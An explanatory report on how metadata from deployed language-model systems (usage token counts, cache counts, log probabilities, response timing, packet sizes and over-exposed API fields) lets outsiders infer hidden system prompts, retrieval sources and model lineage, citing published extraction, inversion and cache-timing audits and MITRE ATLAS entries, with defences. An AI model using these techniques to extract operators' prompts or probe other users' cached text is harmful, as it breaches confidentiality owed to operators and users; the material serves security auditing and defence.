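# What metadata reveals about the prompts, retrieval and origins of deployed AI systems

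## What counts as metadata in a deployed AI system, and who can see it?

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the software that puts it to work, such as a support chat on a bank's website or a tool that sorts insurance claims. Metadata is everything the system emits or exposes about a request or about itself, other than the text of the answer. Most people see only that text, but the system also returns counts of how much the model processed, an identifier for the request, and sometimes a list of sources. Metadata also includes the time a reply takes and the size of its packets, both of which can be measured, and the error message that replaces the answer when something breaks.

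Metadata includes the number of words in an answer but not the words themselves. Sources that come in a separate field are also metadata, while a citation that the model writes into a sentence is part of the answer.

The software around a model handles information that the operator (the organisation that builds and runs the application) may not want to publish. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, defines a large language model (LLM) system as a set of software components. Besides the model, these can include a user interface, databases, modules that process input and output, and APIs, which programs use to call one another. Each component may keep its own records and add its own fields to the reply, so a secret can leak through these even if it never appears in the answer.

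### One request through a claims assistant

Larkfield Mutual and its claims assistant are fictional. Customers use the assistant on the web or on a phone to ask what their policies cover and to file claims.

Larkfield's developers wrote a system prompt for it, which gives standing instructions on tone, what to refuse and when to hand over to a person. The prompt is 1,200 tokens long. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Another 800 tokens define tools, which are functions the model can call to look up a policy, open a claim or request a risk score. The assistant also has a knowledge base, a collection of 4,000 documents that it searches before it answers. These include policy wordings, the claims-handling manual and an internal guide on when to suspect fraud.

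The risk model is a separate, more old-fashioned system. It takes 40 features (input variables), such as the number of days between the start of a policy and the claim, and returns a score between 0 and 1. A human investigator looks at any claim that scores above 0.7. The language model began as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. A contractor trained it further on old claim letters, and a provider (the company that serves the model to the application) runs it on hardware that many customers share.

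Suppose a policyholder asks whether her policy covers storm damage to a fence. Her browser sends the question to Larkfield's application server with a session identifier. The exchange already has a destination, a size and a start time. The headers of the server's reply may include the name and version of its software. The server also starts a trace, a structured record of how this request moves through the application, which engineers keep for debugging.

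Next the server assembles the prompt. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the server must send the whole context each time, including the earlier turns of the conversation. The server also searches for relevant documents and adds passages from them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). To find these passages, it turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with the stored embeddings of the passages. The search uses a query, which the software may have rewritten, returns document identifiers and titles with a similarity score for each match, and adds a delay.

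Say the search returns four passages of 300 tokens each, and the question is 12 tokens long. On the first turn there is no history, so the prompt comes to 1,200 + 800 + 1,200 + 12 = 3,212 tokens, not counting the few that mark the boundaries between parts. The policyholder wrote 12 of them, and the other 3,200 are the hidden prompt, which is all the text the model receives that the user didn't write and can't see.

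The prompt then goes to a gateway, an intermediary that passes requests from many customers to one or more providers. A gateway typically attaches a request identifier, the provider and model it chose, a price, and Larkfield's remaining allowance. If one provider is down, the gateway may try another, which can change the model name in the reply.

The provider runs the model on an inference server, which has to process the prompt before it can produce the first token of the answer. This processing accounts for much of the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the start of the reply. Many servers keep a prefix cache, which stores the computation for the opening of a prompt so the server can reuse it when a later prompt begins with the same tokens. Larkfield's developers therefore put the system prompt and tool definitions first, since these do not change between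 requests, and the retrieved passages and the question last.

Customers usually pay by the token, so the inference server counts input tokens, output tokens and often the tokens it took from the cache. It also records whether the answer ended naturally, reached a length limit or was stopped by a filter. Some services also return log probabilities on request. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token, so −0.105 means a probability of about 0.90 and 0 means certainty.

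The model sends its answer back in small pieces as it produces them, through the gateway and the application server to the browser. Encryption hides the words in each piece, but someone watching the network traffic can still measure the size of each packet and the time between packets.

If the policyholder then files a claim, the application server computes the 40 features and calls the risk model. The call returns a score, the model's version number and perhaps a ranking of the features that raised the score. She sees a message that she will have a decision within five days.

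### What the metadata can disclose, and to whom

Larkfield has three kinds of secret to protect. Prompt structure means the parts of the hidden prompt, their order and length, and which of them change between requests. An outsider could know that the prompt begins with 2,000 fixed tokens without knowing any of their text. A retrieval signal is any sign of what the system searched for, found, ranked or used. The fraud guide's title in a source list would be a retrieval signal even if the answer used nothing from the guide. Lineage is where the models came from. For the language model, it is the chain from the open-weight base through the contractor's further training. For the risk model, it is the record of which source data and transformations produced each feature. A competitor who saw a feature named after a commercial flood index would learn where Larkfield buys its data.

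Some parties are authorised to see most of this. Larkfield's engineers can read the traces, and the gateway and the provider ordinarily handle the whole prompt in readable form. An outsider is anyone without authorised access to the system's internals, and what outsiders can see varies a good deal.

An ordinary account holder counts as an outsider, and is probably the best placed of them. Browser developer tools display every response in full, including fields the page never shows. The account holder can also choose the question, repeat it, change one word and compare the results, which someone who only watches can't do.

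Another customer on the same hardware can observe the effects of contention and reuse, but not Larkfield's replies. If the provider shares one prefix cache among its customers, the speed of that customer's request can depend on what Larkfield's users sent a moment earlier. Moia and colleagues include shared infrastructure among the design choices in their analysis of LLM systems.

Someone watching the network, such as the owner of a café's wireless network or an internet provider, can see that a phone contacted the assistant, when it did so, and how large each encrypted packet was. They normally cannot choose the questions, so they can only observe traffic from the questions the policyholder asks.

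Another observer is someone who finds an open endpoint, an address that responds without requiring a login. It might be a page of server statistics, a trace viewer or a misplaced configuration file. This observer needs no skill in measurement. If the trace viewer is open, they can read what Larkfield's engineers read, possibly including the full text of the prompt and other people's conversations. This access depends on a mistake by the operator, whereas the account holder and the network watcher can gather metadata even when the system works as designed.

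### Fields, side channels and asking the model

Suppose the reply to the fence question includes a field that gives the number of input tokens as 3,212. The policyholder can subtract the 12 tokens in her question and find that 3,200 came from elsewhere. This is a disclosed field, meaning that the software reports a fact and the reader needs at most arithmetic to interpret it. Such a field can still mislead, because it shows only what the software recorded. A model name, for example, may be an alias that Larkfield made up, or the gateway may have rewritten it.

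Suppose there is no such field, but the answer starts after 0.9 seconds the first time and after 0.4 seconds when she repeats the question. A prefix cache would explain the difference, but so would a drop in server load. Time to first token is a side channel here, meaning a measurable by-product of computation that depends on hidden information. The strength of any inference from it depends on how many times she repeats the measurement and which other explanations she can rule out. An operator can delete a field, but removing a side channel is harder because every computation takes some time and every message has some size.

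Many people try to get a hidden prompt by asking the model to recite its instructions. Anything it recites is answer text, not metadata. The model generates a recited prompt in the same way as any other text, and may refuse, paraphrase or make something up. A token count comes from the surrounding software, so training the model to withhold its prompt doesn't affect the count. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction, listing metadata and prompts as separate leakage vectors in custom GPTs.

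### When the server sends everything

Account holders can see so much partly because of a common fault in web software that is unrelated to AI. *Testing for Excessive Data Exposure* (2026), part of a testing guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), defines the fault as an API returning more data than the client needs to display or function. This usually happens because developers find it convenient to convert a whole database object to text, send it, and let the code in the browser or app pick out what to show. *API 03:2019 — Excessive data exposure* describes how an attacker can call the API directly and read what the interface would have filtered out.

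In Larkfield's case, the server might answer a new claim with the complete claim record. The page displays only the promise of a decision within five days, but the response also contains the risk score of 0.83, the risk model's version number and the names of the features that raised the score. Anyone who looks at the traffic can read these without breaking into any system.

Developers of AI applications can make the same mistake in a second way. A provider sends token counts, cache counts and a model identifier to the operator for legitimate purposes such as billing. If the operator's server passes the provider's reply to the browser unchanged, the account holder receives all those fields too. Error messages are easy to overlook, which is presumably why the checklist in *API 03:2019 — Excessive data exposure* includes defining what error responses may contain.

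Apigee's *OWASP top API threats*, a guide to Google's API-management product, advises assuming that attackers will compromise any public app and never trusting one to filter response data. OWASP's 2019 list of API risks called this fault "excessive data exposure" and gave it its own entry. Rapid7's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks 2023* (2023) explains that the 2023 edition combined it with "mass assignment", in which a client changes fields it should not be able to change, under the heading "broken object property level authorization". OWASP's testing guide still uses the older name.

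### How MITRE ATLAS classifies these discoveries

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). Security teams use its technique numbers to label findings. Since September 2025 the entries have also carried a maturity label for the strength of the evidence; "Feasible", according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has these entries closest to the present subject:

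| Technique | Current name | Maturity | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0063 | Discover AI Model Outputs | Demonstrated | Scores and other surplus outputs |
| AML.T0069 | Discover LLM System Information | Demonstrated | Prompt structure and content |
| AML.T0056 | Extract LLM System Prompt | Feasible | The text of the system prompt |
| AML.T0064 | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Demonstrated | Retrieval signals |
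| AML.T0084 | Discover AI Agent Configuration | Demonstrated | Tools, data sources, triggers |

Discover AI Model Outputs is nearly the same as excessive data exposure. It covers outputs "such as class scores" that the system does not need to function and that its designers did not intend for the end user, whether they appear in logs or in API responses. Larkfield's exposed risk score is one such output.

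Discover LLM System Information has three sub-techniques, two of which concern structure more than wording. Special Character Sets covers delimiters, such as those that separate retrieved passages from the user's question. System Instruction Keywords covers function and object names that have a special meaning for the model. The third, System Prompt, overlaps heavily with Extract LLM System Prompt, yet MITRE labels the sub-technique "Demonstrated" and the separate entry only "Feasible". The different labels probably reflect how MITRE keeps its records more than how strong the evidence is. The extraction entry also describes system prompts as valuable intellectual property, whereas OWASP advises operators not to rely on system prompts staying secret.

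The nearest match for lineage is AML.T0014. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Family* defines it as learning a model's general family from documentation or from the model's responses to carefully constructed examples. None of these definitions covers the lineage of features.

The catalogue fits metadata imperfectly in other ways. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, lists Discover LLM System Information under the tactic "Discovery", which MITRE associates with gathering information after a compromise. But a policyholder can read her own network traffic without compromising anything. Gather RAG-Indexed Targets fits better, since MITRE gives it as an example of "Reconnaissance", the planning stage, and the technique's definition includes watching a system for any indication of its data sources.

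Timing and packet size appear in neither the system-information entry nor the model-outputs entry, although the phrase "interactions with the LLM" in the system-information entry is broad enough to include them. To guard against the discovery of system information, MITRE recommends a guardrail that blocks output containing prompts, secrets or configuration details. This kind of filter inspects text, so it does not catch a token count or a half-second delay.

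## What do the counts and probabilities in a reply reveal about the hidden prompt?

A model's reply normally comes with a usage record, which lists the token counts the provider uses for billing. As the Larkfield policyholder found, subtracting the token count of one's own message from the input count gives the length of the hidden prompt. The cached count can also show how much of that prompt stays the same between requests. Log probabilities depend on the hidden text's content as well as its length, but recovering words from them takes far more effort.

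### What the usage record contains

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google list cached tokens separately in their APIs because they charge less for them, but they define "input" differently. In OpenAI's caching guide, the input count covers the whole prompt, including cached tokens. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* divides the prompt among three fields: tokens read from the cache, tokens written to it, and tokens after the last point the developer marked for caching. Only the third is called `input_tokens`. In one of Anthropic's examples, the prompt contains all of *Pride and Prejudice*, but `input_tokens` is 21 because the other 188,086 tokens are counted in a cache field.

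Google counts tokens differently again. According to LangChain4j's *Class GoogleGenAiTokenUsage*, part of the documentation for an open-source library that calls Google's models, the input count includes cached tokens but not the results that tools feed back to the model or "thoughts", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Google counts each of those separately.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
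|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | `input_tokens` | Sum of three fields | `promptTokenCount`, plus `toolUsePromptTokenCount` |
| Read from the cache | `cached_tokens` | `cache_read_input_tokens` | `cachedContentTokenCount` |
| Reasoning | `reasoning_tokens` | No separate field in the sample replies | `thoughtsTokenCount` |
| Precision of the cached count | Multiple of 128 before GPT-5.6, exact since | Exact length up to the developer's mark | No rounding in the definition |

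Reasoning token counts measure hidden output, so an outsider can learn little about the prompt from them. In an example from Microsoft's *Prompt caching*, 576 of the 1,518 output tokens were reasoning that the user would never see. A tool count is more useful, since a figure above zero means the model called a tool and got text back.

Intermediaries make the fields harder to interpret. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, offers several companies' models through one API. A sample reply in its *How to Use Prompt Caching in Serverless Inference* lists 14 prompt tokens and 114 total tokens, but the total excludes another 1,043 tokens listed in a cache field. Someone who read only the prompt field would miss nearly all of the prompt. The gateway described in LiteLLM's *Prompt Caching* converts the counts from every provider it supports to OpenAI's format, so the field names are poor evidence of who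 ran the model.

### Measuring a hidden prompt by subtraction

A fictional ferry company's chat assistant forwards the provider's usage record to the browser. A passenger starts a conversation with a 7-token message, and the record lists 1,859 input tokens, 1,280 of them from the cache. She subtracts her 7 and gets 1,852 hidden tokens, or about 1,400 words of English.

She can use the cached count to divide those 1,852 tokens in two. A prefix cache can only reuse text that matches from the first token, so the 1,280 cached tokens belong to an opening that some earlier request shared. When OpenAI launched caching, the cached part started at 1,024 tokens and grew in steps of 128. Under that rule, the next possible count after 1,280 is 1,408, so the shared opening must be 1,280 to 1,407 tokens long. The remaining 445 to 572 hidden tokens (1,852 − 1,407 to 1,852 − 1,280) vary from request to request.

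The passenger might guess that the opening holds instructions and tool definitions, and that the rest holds timetable passages or details of her booking, but the counts can't confirm this. Some of the second part may also be the same in every prompt, because the cache stops at the first difference. If the company ends every prompt with the same reminder to be polite, for example, that reminder falls in the "varying" part too.

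### What the subtraction assumes

Some of the 1,852 tokens are template overhead, the markers that separate one speaker's text from another's. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports 7 such tokens per query on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Glitch9's *Class AnthropicUsage*, a software kit's copy of Anthropic's reference text, says that token counts will not exactly match the visible content because the API reformats each request. Without the right tokenizer, the passenger might also count her 7-token message as 8. These errors are small next to 1,852, but they would matter for a hidden prompt of 30 tokens.

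Unlike the total, the split between cached and uncached tokens depends on whether the operator puts the fixed text first. Providers advise this because it saves money, but if a developer starts the prompt with the current time, almost none of it will be read from the cache, however long the instructions are.

The cache also has to be warm, meaning that the machine handling the request still holds the computation from a recent request with the same opening. The first passenger of the morning may see a cached count of zero. If she then repeats her question, the second request can match the first all the way through the retrieved passages, and the count could reach 1,792, the largest multiple of 128 below 1,859. Asking a different question avoids this.

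A zero can also mean that the prompt is too short to cache. Anthropic's minimum is 512 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4,096 for the older Opus 4.6. According to LiteLLM, providers skip caching below the minimum without returning an error.

The weakest assumption is that the cache always works in steps of 128 tokens. OpenAI's tutorial *Prompt Caching 201* describes this as a general rule, but the company's current guide gives different rules for different generations of model. For GPT-5.5, the cache can stop only at points 2,048 tokens apart, counted from the start of OpenAI's own hidden system message, which comes before anything the developer writes. To get the reported figure, OpenAI subtracts the length of that message and rounds down to a multiple of 128. A figure of 1,280 therefore still looks like a match of ten 128-token steps, but the true opening could be well over 1,407 tokens long,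 and the passenger can only conclude that it has at least 1,280.

She would instead learn roughly how long OpenAI's own message is. If the match stopped at the 2,048 mark and the recorded figure is 1,280, that message takes up between 641 and 768 tokens. This range is calculated from the published rules, not measured.

From GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI reports the exact boundary. A developer can mark the end of the fixed text, and if the ferry company did so at token 1,396, the passenger would see that number and know that exactly 456 hidden tokens follow. If the company left the choice to OpenAI, the cache would save the prompt only up to the end of the latest user message, so a new question would not match and she would probably see zero. The newer interface therefore reveals more when the developer has tuned the caching well and less when the developer has ignored it. Other providers follow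 different rules. The example in xAI's *Prompt Caching* has 98 cached tokens in a prompt of 125, which fits neither OpenAI's steps of 128 nor its minimum of 1,024.

### Spotting an edit to the prompt

Comparing two counts is safer than interpreting one, because the template overhead and any error in measuring the message cancel out. If the ferry passenger sends the same greeting on Monday and Tuesday and the input count goes from 1,859 to 1,931, the hidden prompt has grown by 72 tokens. She should choose a message that doesn't trigger a search, because otherwise the extra tokens may come from a longer timetable. The prompt can also change while the count stays the same, for example if a developer replaces "always" with "never".

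A longer prompt doesn't prove that someone rewrote the instructions, either. Anthropic documents that turning on web search or citations modifies the system prompt, and that the API also writes the model's reasoning settings into the prompt. An operator who changes one of these settings may change the count without editing its own text.

The cached count can show where an edit begins, because reuse stops at the first changed token. Suppose Larkfield's claims assistant, which has 800 tokens of tool definitions and 1,200 tokens of system prompt, runs on Anthropic's API and leaks the usage record. Anthropic puts tool definitions before the system prompt, and Larkfield's developers have marked the end of each for caching. Normally, a policyholder sees 2,000 tokens read from the cache. Then a developer edits the system prompt, and the next request shows 800 tokens read and 1,260 written. The policyholder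 can infer that the tools stayed the same, that they take up 800 tokens, and that the system prompt is now 60 tokens longer. She sees this split only if hers is the first request after the edit, because that request caches the new version and later ones will show 2,060 tokens read.

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep caches separate between organisations, but Larkfield's customers all use Larkfield's organisation. OpenAI's guide warns of "cache-hit probing", in which one user submits guesses at another user's text and checks for a cache hit. It suggests that operators give each customer a separate cache key. Removing the count from the reply doesn't fully prevent probing, because a cache hit also makes the answer start sooner.

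### Who gets to see the counts

The usage record normally stays on the operator's server, so a visitor to a well-built chat page never receives it. The ferry passenger saw hers only because of the excessive data exposure described earlier.

Mobile apps are a partial exception. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, has a library for Apple devices that gives code on the phone the prompt, cached and tool token counts. React Native Firebase lists the same fields for apps written in JavaScript. A user who can inspect the app's traffic can read these counts. But if the app also assembles its prompt on the phone, the request contains the prompt itself, so there is no need to infer its length. The counts are most useful when the prompt stays on a server but the full reply reaches the user's device.

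Developers who pay for an API see the record every time. For them, the hidden text is whatever a provider or reseller adds to their prompts, and the same subtraction applies.

### Why probabilities carry traces of earlier text

A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 entries, and the software then chooses the next token using those probabilities. The probabilities depend on all the text in the model's input, including the hidden prompt. An instruction to write formally would lower the probability of "Hi" as an opening, even if the reply would have started with "Dear" without the instruction.

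Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how long an early word continues to affect a model's next-token probabilities in *Language Model Inversion*. They took 100 texts from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym, and compared the probabilities before and after. A standard measure of difference, which gives most weight to the most likely tokens, could fall to zero as more text followed the swapped word, but comparing the stored numbers bit by bit still showed differences. Much of the evidence about early words was in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never choose.

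They then trained a second model, an inverter, to turn probabilities back into prompts. They used T5-base, a text model with 222 million parameters. For each training example, the inverter received the probabilities that Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, assigned to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and learned to reconstruct the prompt that produced them. They trained it on 2.33 million instructions and capped sequences at 64 tokens.

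On held-out instructions, the inverter recovered 26.6% of prompts word for word from the base version of Llama 2 and 23.4% from the chat version. An inverter trained on the text of the chat version's answers recovered no prompts exactly, and none of the 20 hand-written requests to reveal the prompt worked on that version either. The base version tends to repeat text it is given, and the best of those requests recovered 36.5% of its prompts, compared with 26.6% for the first inverter.

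Recovered prompts that were nearly right usually kept the topic and sentence structure but got the names wrong. For example, a question about Steinbeck and *Of Mice and Men* was recovered as a question about Salinger and *The Catcher in the Rye*. An outsider who reads a recovered prompt therefore can't assume its product names or figures are right.

The inverter reconstructed prompts poorly unless it had almost the entire distribution, and commercial services returned only the top few log probabilities. Morris and colleagues got round this with logit bias, a setting that lets a customer raise or lower the score of a chosen token, usually to discourage unwanted words. The smallest boost that makes a token the model's first choice equals the gap between its original score and the highest score. Finding that boost for every token in the vocabulary takes a great many queries.

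### How a few thousand numbers determine the rest

In 2024 two groups independently found that most of those queries were unnecessary. Just before its output, a language model holds its state as a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of that list, usually a few thousand, is the hidden dimension. The model multiplies the hidden state *h* by a final matrix *W* to get *Wh*, which contains one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

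Suppose a toy model has a hidden state of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and a vocabulary of four tokens, with scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*. One prompt gives *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, so the scores are 3, 1, 4 and 5. A second gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, so the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 0. A third gives *a* = 4 and *b* = 3, so the scores are 4, 3, 7 and 5, which is the sum of the first two lists. Every further list will be a weighted sum of the first two, so someone who sees only the scores can work out that the hidden state has two numbers. The same holds for a real model with a vocabulary of 100,000, except that it takes a few thousand lists before every new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones.

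Services return log probabilities and not scores, but the difference is easy to remove. The log probability of token *i* is its score *z*ᵢ minus a constant that is the same for every token in that reply:

log *p*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Subtracting one token's log probability from another's cancels the constant and leaves the difference between their scores. If token *i* is outside the top five, the customer can add a large bias *B* to its score so that it appears there with a reference token *r*. The difference between their unbiased scores is log *p*ᵢ − log *p*ᵣ − *B*, where both log probabilities come from the biased reply.

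Carlini and colleagues collected score lists from random prompts, stacked them into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. Rounding errors keep the surplus values slightly above zero, so the researchers estimated the model's hidden dimension from where the values dropped most sharply. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the estimate was 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, whose documented dimension is 768, it was 757, and the team found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

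With OpenAI's permission, they then ran the attack on five of its production models. They found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, spending one or two dollars on queries for each. They also found the dimensions of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, which cost $200 and $800, but OpenAI asked them not to publish those figures. OpenAI confirmed all five results. For under $20, they also extracted the whole final matrix of ada and babbage, up to a transformation that outputs alone can't determine. They saw no obvious way to extract deeper layers.

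Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. Nearly 6,000 outputs gave a drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the real figure was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only push the estimate up. That guess is reasonable but much less certain than the confirmed results. They also suggested that the model probably had around 7 billion active parameters, based on other models of that width.

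The geometry that reveals hidden dimension, a property of the model, also lets an outsider tell a change of prompt from a change of model. A model's final matrix alone determines the subspace that its possible outputs fill, which Finlayson and colleagues call the model's image. Editing the hidden prompt moves the outputs within the image, while retraining the whole model changes the image itself. If the probabilities for a fixed message change but the image doesn't, either the hidden prompt has changed or someone has retrained part of the model without changing the last layer.

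A token count could help to distinguish a changed prompt from a retrained model, since retraining doesn't lengthen a prompt. But a single changed probability is weak evidence of either. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API returned slightly different values for identical requests, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware.

### Inversion with less data per step and more steps

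Since a few thousand log probabilities determine all the others, an inverter doesn't need the full list. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) built an inverter that uses this fact in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the earlier method would need 100,277 log probabilities to describe one step of the model's output, and theirs would need about 4,600. The smaller input left room for more steps, so their inverter reads the probabilities for a whole run of tokens. They included more steps because part of a prompt may leave little trace in the first token of an answer but a clear one in the twentieth.

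The table gives the share of hidden prompts that each method recovered word for word from Llama 2 Chat. Nazir and colleagues used the text-only inverter, a method from 2024, for comparison.

| Hidden prompts | Morris and colleagues, one step | Text-only inverter | Nazir and colleagues, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 23.4% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| Requests for code | 8.2% | 16.9% | 60.5% |
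| Helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues | 6.6% | 1.2% | 13.0% |

Part of the gain comes from the model echoing its prompt in its answer, so some but not all of what the inverter picks up appears there too. In one case, the inverter recovered "felt" when the nearest word in the output was "have".

The results are much weaker for system prompts, which an operator would worry about most. The 64-step inverter scored 38.3 and 34.1 out of 100 for token overlap on two collections of system messages, compared with 88.9 on ordinary instructions. Overlap counts shared tokens in any order, so common words raise the score without revealing much. After further training on 50 examples from each collection, the scores rose to 50.7 and 43.7. Nazir and colleagues think the difficulty probably comes from chat models' later training, which discourages them from disclosing system messages. They also expect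 a large and varied set of real system prompts to improve recovery a lot, so these early scores may not be the limit.

Recovery also depends on the target model. Inverters trained on 16 steps and given 32 recovered 45.4% of familiar prompts exactly for Llama 2 Chat, but 32.6% for the newer Llama 3 Instruct. An inverter trained on one model works badly on others. When the team used their Llama 2 inverter on Mistral 7B Instruct, a model from another company, its overlap score on familiar prompts was 37.7, compared with 61.0 for the text-only method.

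To recover Larkfield's system prompt this way, an attacker would need log probabilities from the assistant and a way to query the same model with about two million known prompts. The open-weight base model makes those queries easier, since anyone can run a copy, but the contractor's further training makes them harder again because the copy would no longer be the same model. Based on the published numbers, an attacker could plausibly recover a short instruction, but not Larkfield's whole 1,200-token prompt.

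### What providers restricted

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive after Carlini and colleagues told them about it. OpenAI had already closed a related route in 2023, when it stopped customers from requesting the log probabilities of the prompt's tokens.

Most restrictions take away something customers use. Removing logit bias stops the published methods, but developers rely on it to control what a model writes. Carlini and colleagues proposed replacing it with a list of banned tokens. Alternatively, a provider could refuse requests that use logit bias and log probabilities together, which would make their attack about ten times as expensive. They also showed that a provider can mislead an attacker by padding the final layer with small random components, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024.

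Hiding log probabilities gives limited protection if the API still allows logit bias, because an attacker who sees only the model's top choice can still search for the smallest boost that puts another token first. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering one full distribution this way from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would take 800,000 calls, compared with 20,000 using log probabilities. Mapping the model's whole image would cost about $16,000 instead of about $400. They thought OpenAI was relying on that expense for protection. But only one person has to pay it and publish the image, and anyone can then use it to reconstruct later outputs from far fewer queries.

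Morris and colleagues' advice has the same problem, because it works only if the provider also removes logit bias. They call it foolproof to return only text and set the temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its top choice. But their own search method works on that output when logit bias is available.

According to Nazir and colleagues, some services had deprecated logit bias by June 2025, but it had not disappeared. An operator that builds on a service offering logit bias and log probabilities can withhold both from its own users. If Larkfield's server accepts only a message and returns only an answer, a policyholder can't set a bias or read a log probability. Even if the server leaked the top five log probabilities, Morris and colleagues' results suggest that she couldn't rebuild the prompt from them. She might notice, though, that they had changed since yesterday.

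## What do response times and packet sizes reveal?

Response times and packet sizes can still be measured after an operator strips every count and probability from a reply. Someone who shares a prefix cache with Larkfield can time responses to test whether a particular text recently passed through the cache. Packet sizes let someone on the network guess what an encrypted conversation is about. Most of these leaks concern users, although timing has also exposed a few facts about models and how gateways handle their customers.

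### Why a repeated opening is faster

For each token of a prompt, a language model computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. In the models behind chat services, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that start with the same 2,000 tokens therefore have the same keys and values for those tokens. A server that stored them while processing the first prompt doesn't have to compute them again for the second.

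vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, stores this work in blocks of 16 tokens. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, explain that it labels each block with a code computed from the block's own tokens and the label of the block before it. If one word near the start changes, every later label changes too, so the match stops there. On the graphics processor (GPU) they used, a match of 1,024 tokens saved 68 to 69 milliseconds.

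If a provider keeps one cache for all its customers, any account holder can send a text, time the reply and find out whether someone else sent the same text recently. The test can reach back anywhere from five minutes to a day, depending on the provider. It gives only a yes or a no, so how useful it is depends on the text the account holder already has. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supposedly leaked system prompt, where a yes would show that somebody uses it. The same test could show that a known confidential document is passing through the service, but not which customer sent it.

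### How many measurements it takes

Suppose a tester sends a long random text from one account, then sends it again from a second account with the same provider and times the second reply. Replies average 180 ms when the request hits the cache and 420 ms when it misses, but network delays and server load give both a standard deviation of 150 ms. If she took one measurement and called anything under 300 ms a hit, she would be wrong about one time in five.

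With ten hits and ten misses, the standard error of the difference between the averages is √(150²/10 + 150²/10), or about 67 ms. The 240 ms difference is about 3.6 standard errors. If the cache did not affect response times, a difference that large would occur in roughly one in a thousand experiments.

This calculation assumes that the measurements are independent and that the two groups differ only in being hits or misses. If she measured all the hits at night and all the misses at noon, she might only be measuring how busy the servers were, so she should measure some of each at both times.

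Every request the tester sends also enters the cache, and mixing doesn't solve this problem. She can avoid it by using a new random text each time, because she controls both accounts. An attacker who wants to know whether a stranger sent a particular text has to test that text, and the first attempt puts it in the cache whether or not the stranger sent it. It is therefore much easier to show that a provider shares its cache than to use that sharing against anyone.

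### The audit of 17 providers

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter version of this experiment on commercial services in September and October 2024. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters. To produce a cache hit, they sent a prompt from one account, then used another account to send a prompt with the same first 95% but a different ending. To produce a miss, they sent a new random prompt.

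Gu and colleagues collected 250 timings of cache hits and 250 of cache misses and compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap, at any given time, between the share of hits and the share of misses that had arrived by then. It doesn't require the timings to follow a bell curve. They reported caching only if a service without it would produce such a large gap less than once in 100 million tests. A full test of a chat model cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

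The researchers tested for caching first with a single user, then with two users in one organisation, and then with two users in unrelated organisations. They found caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and 7 of those shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the cache shared this way belonged to an embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared their caches only within an organisation. This matches both companies' documentation, which is good evidence that the test works.

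A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. The researchers found no timing difference on DeepSeek, even though its token counts confirmed that they were getting cache hits. Some of the other services where they detected nothing may also have had caches.

More than half of the services also sent their own processing time with the reply, often in an undocumented header, which gives an outsider a measurement without network noise. The researchers scored how well the timings separated hits from misses, with 1 as a perfect score. Timings for most services scored around 0.8, while those for Replicate, taken from the server's own figure, scored 1.00.

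The results are now two years old. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

The audit also revealed that OpenAI's model, text-embedding-3-small, is a decoder, assuming that it is a Transformer (the standard design for language models). OpenAI had never published this. The model reused its computation for the opening of a text when given another text with the same opening but a different ending. A decoder can do this because its computation for each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. Some embedding models are instead encoders, in which the computation for every token depends on the whole text, so a different ending changes the computation for the opening. Giving each customer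 a separate cache wouldn't have hidden the design, because one account is enough to run the test.

### From a yes or no to a whole prompt

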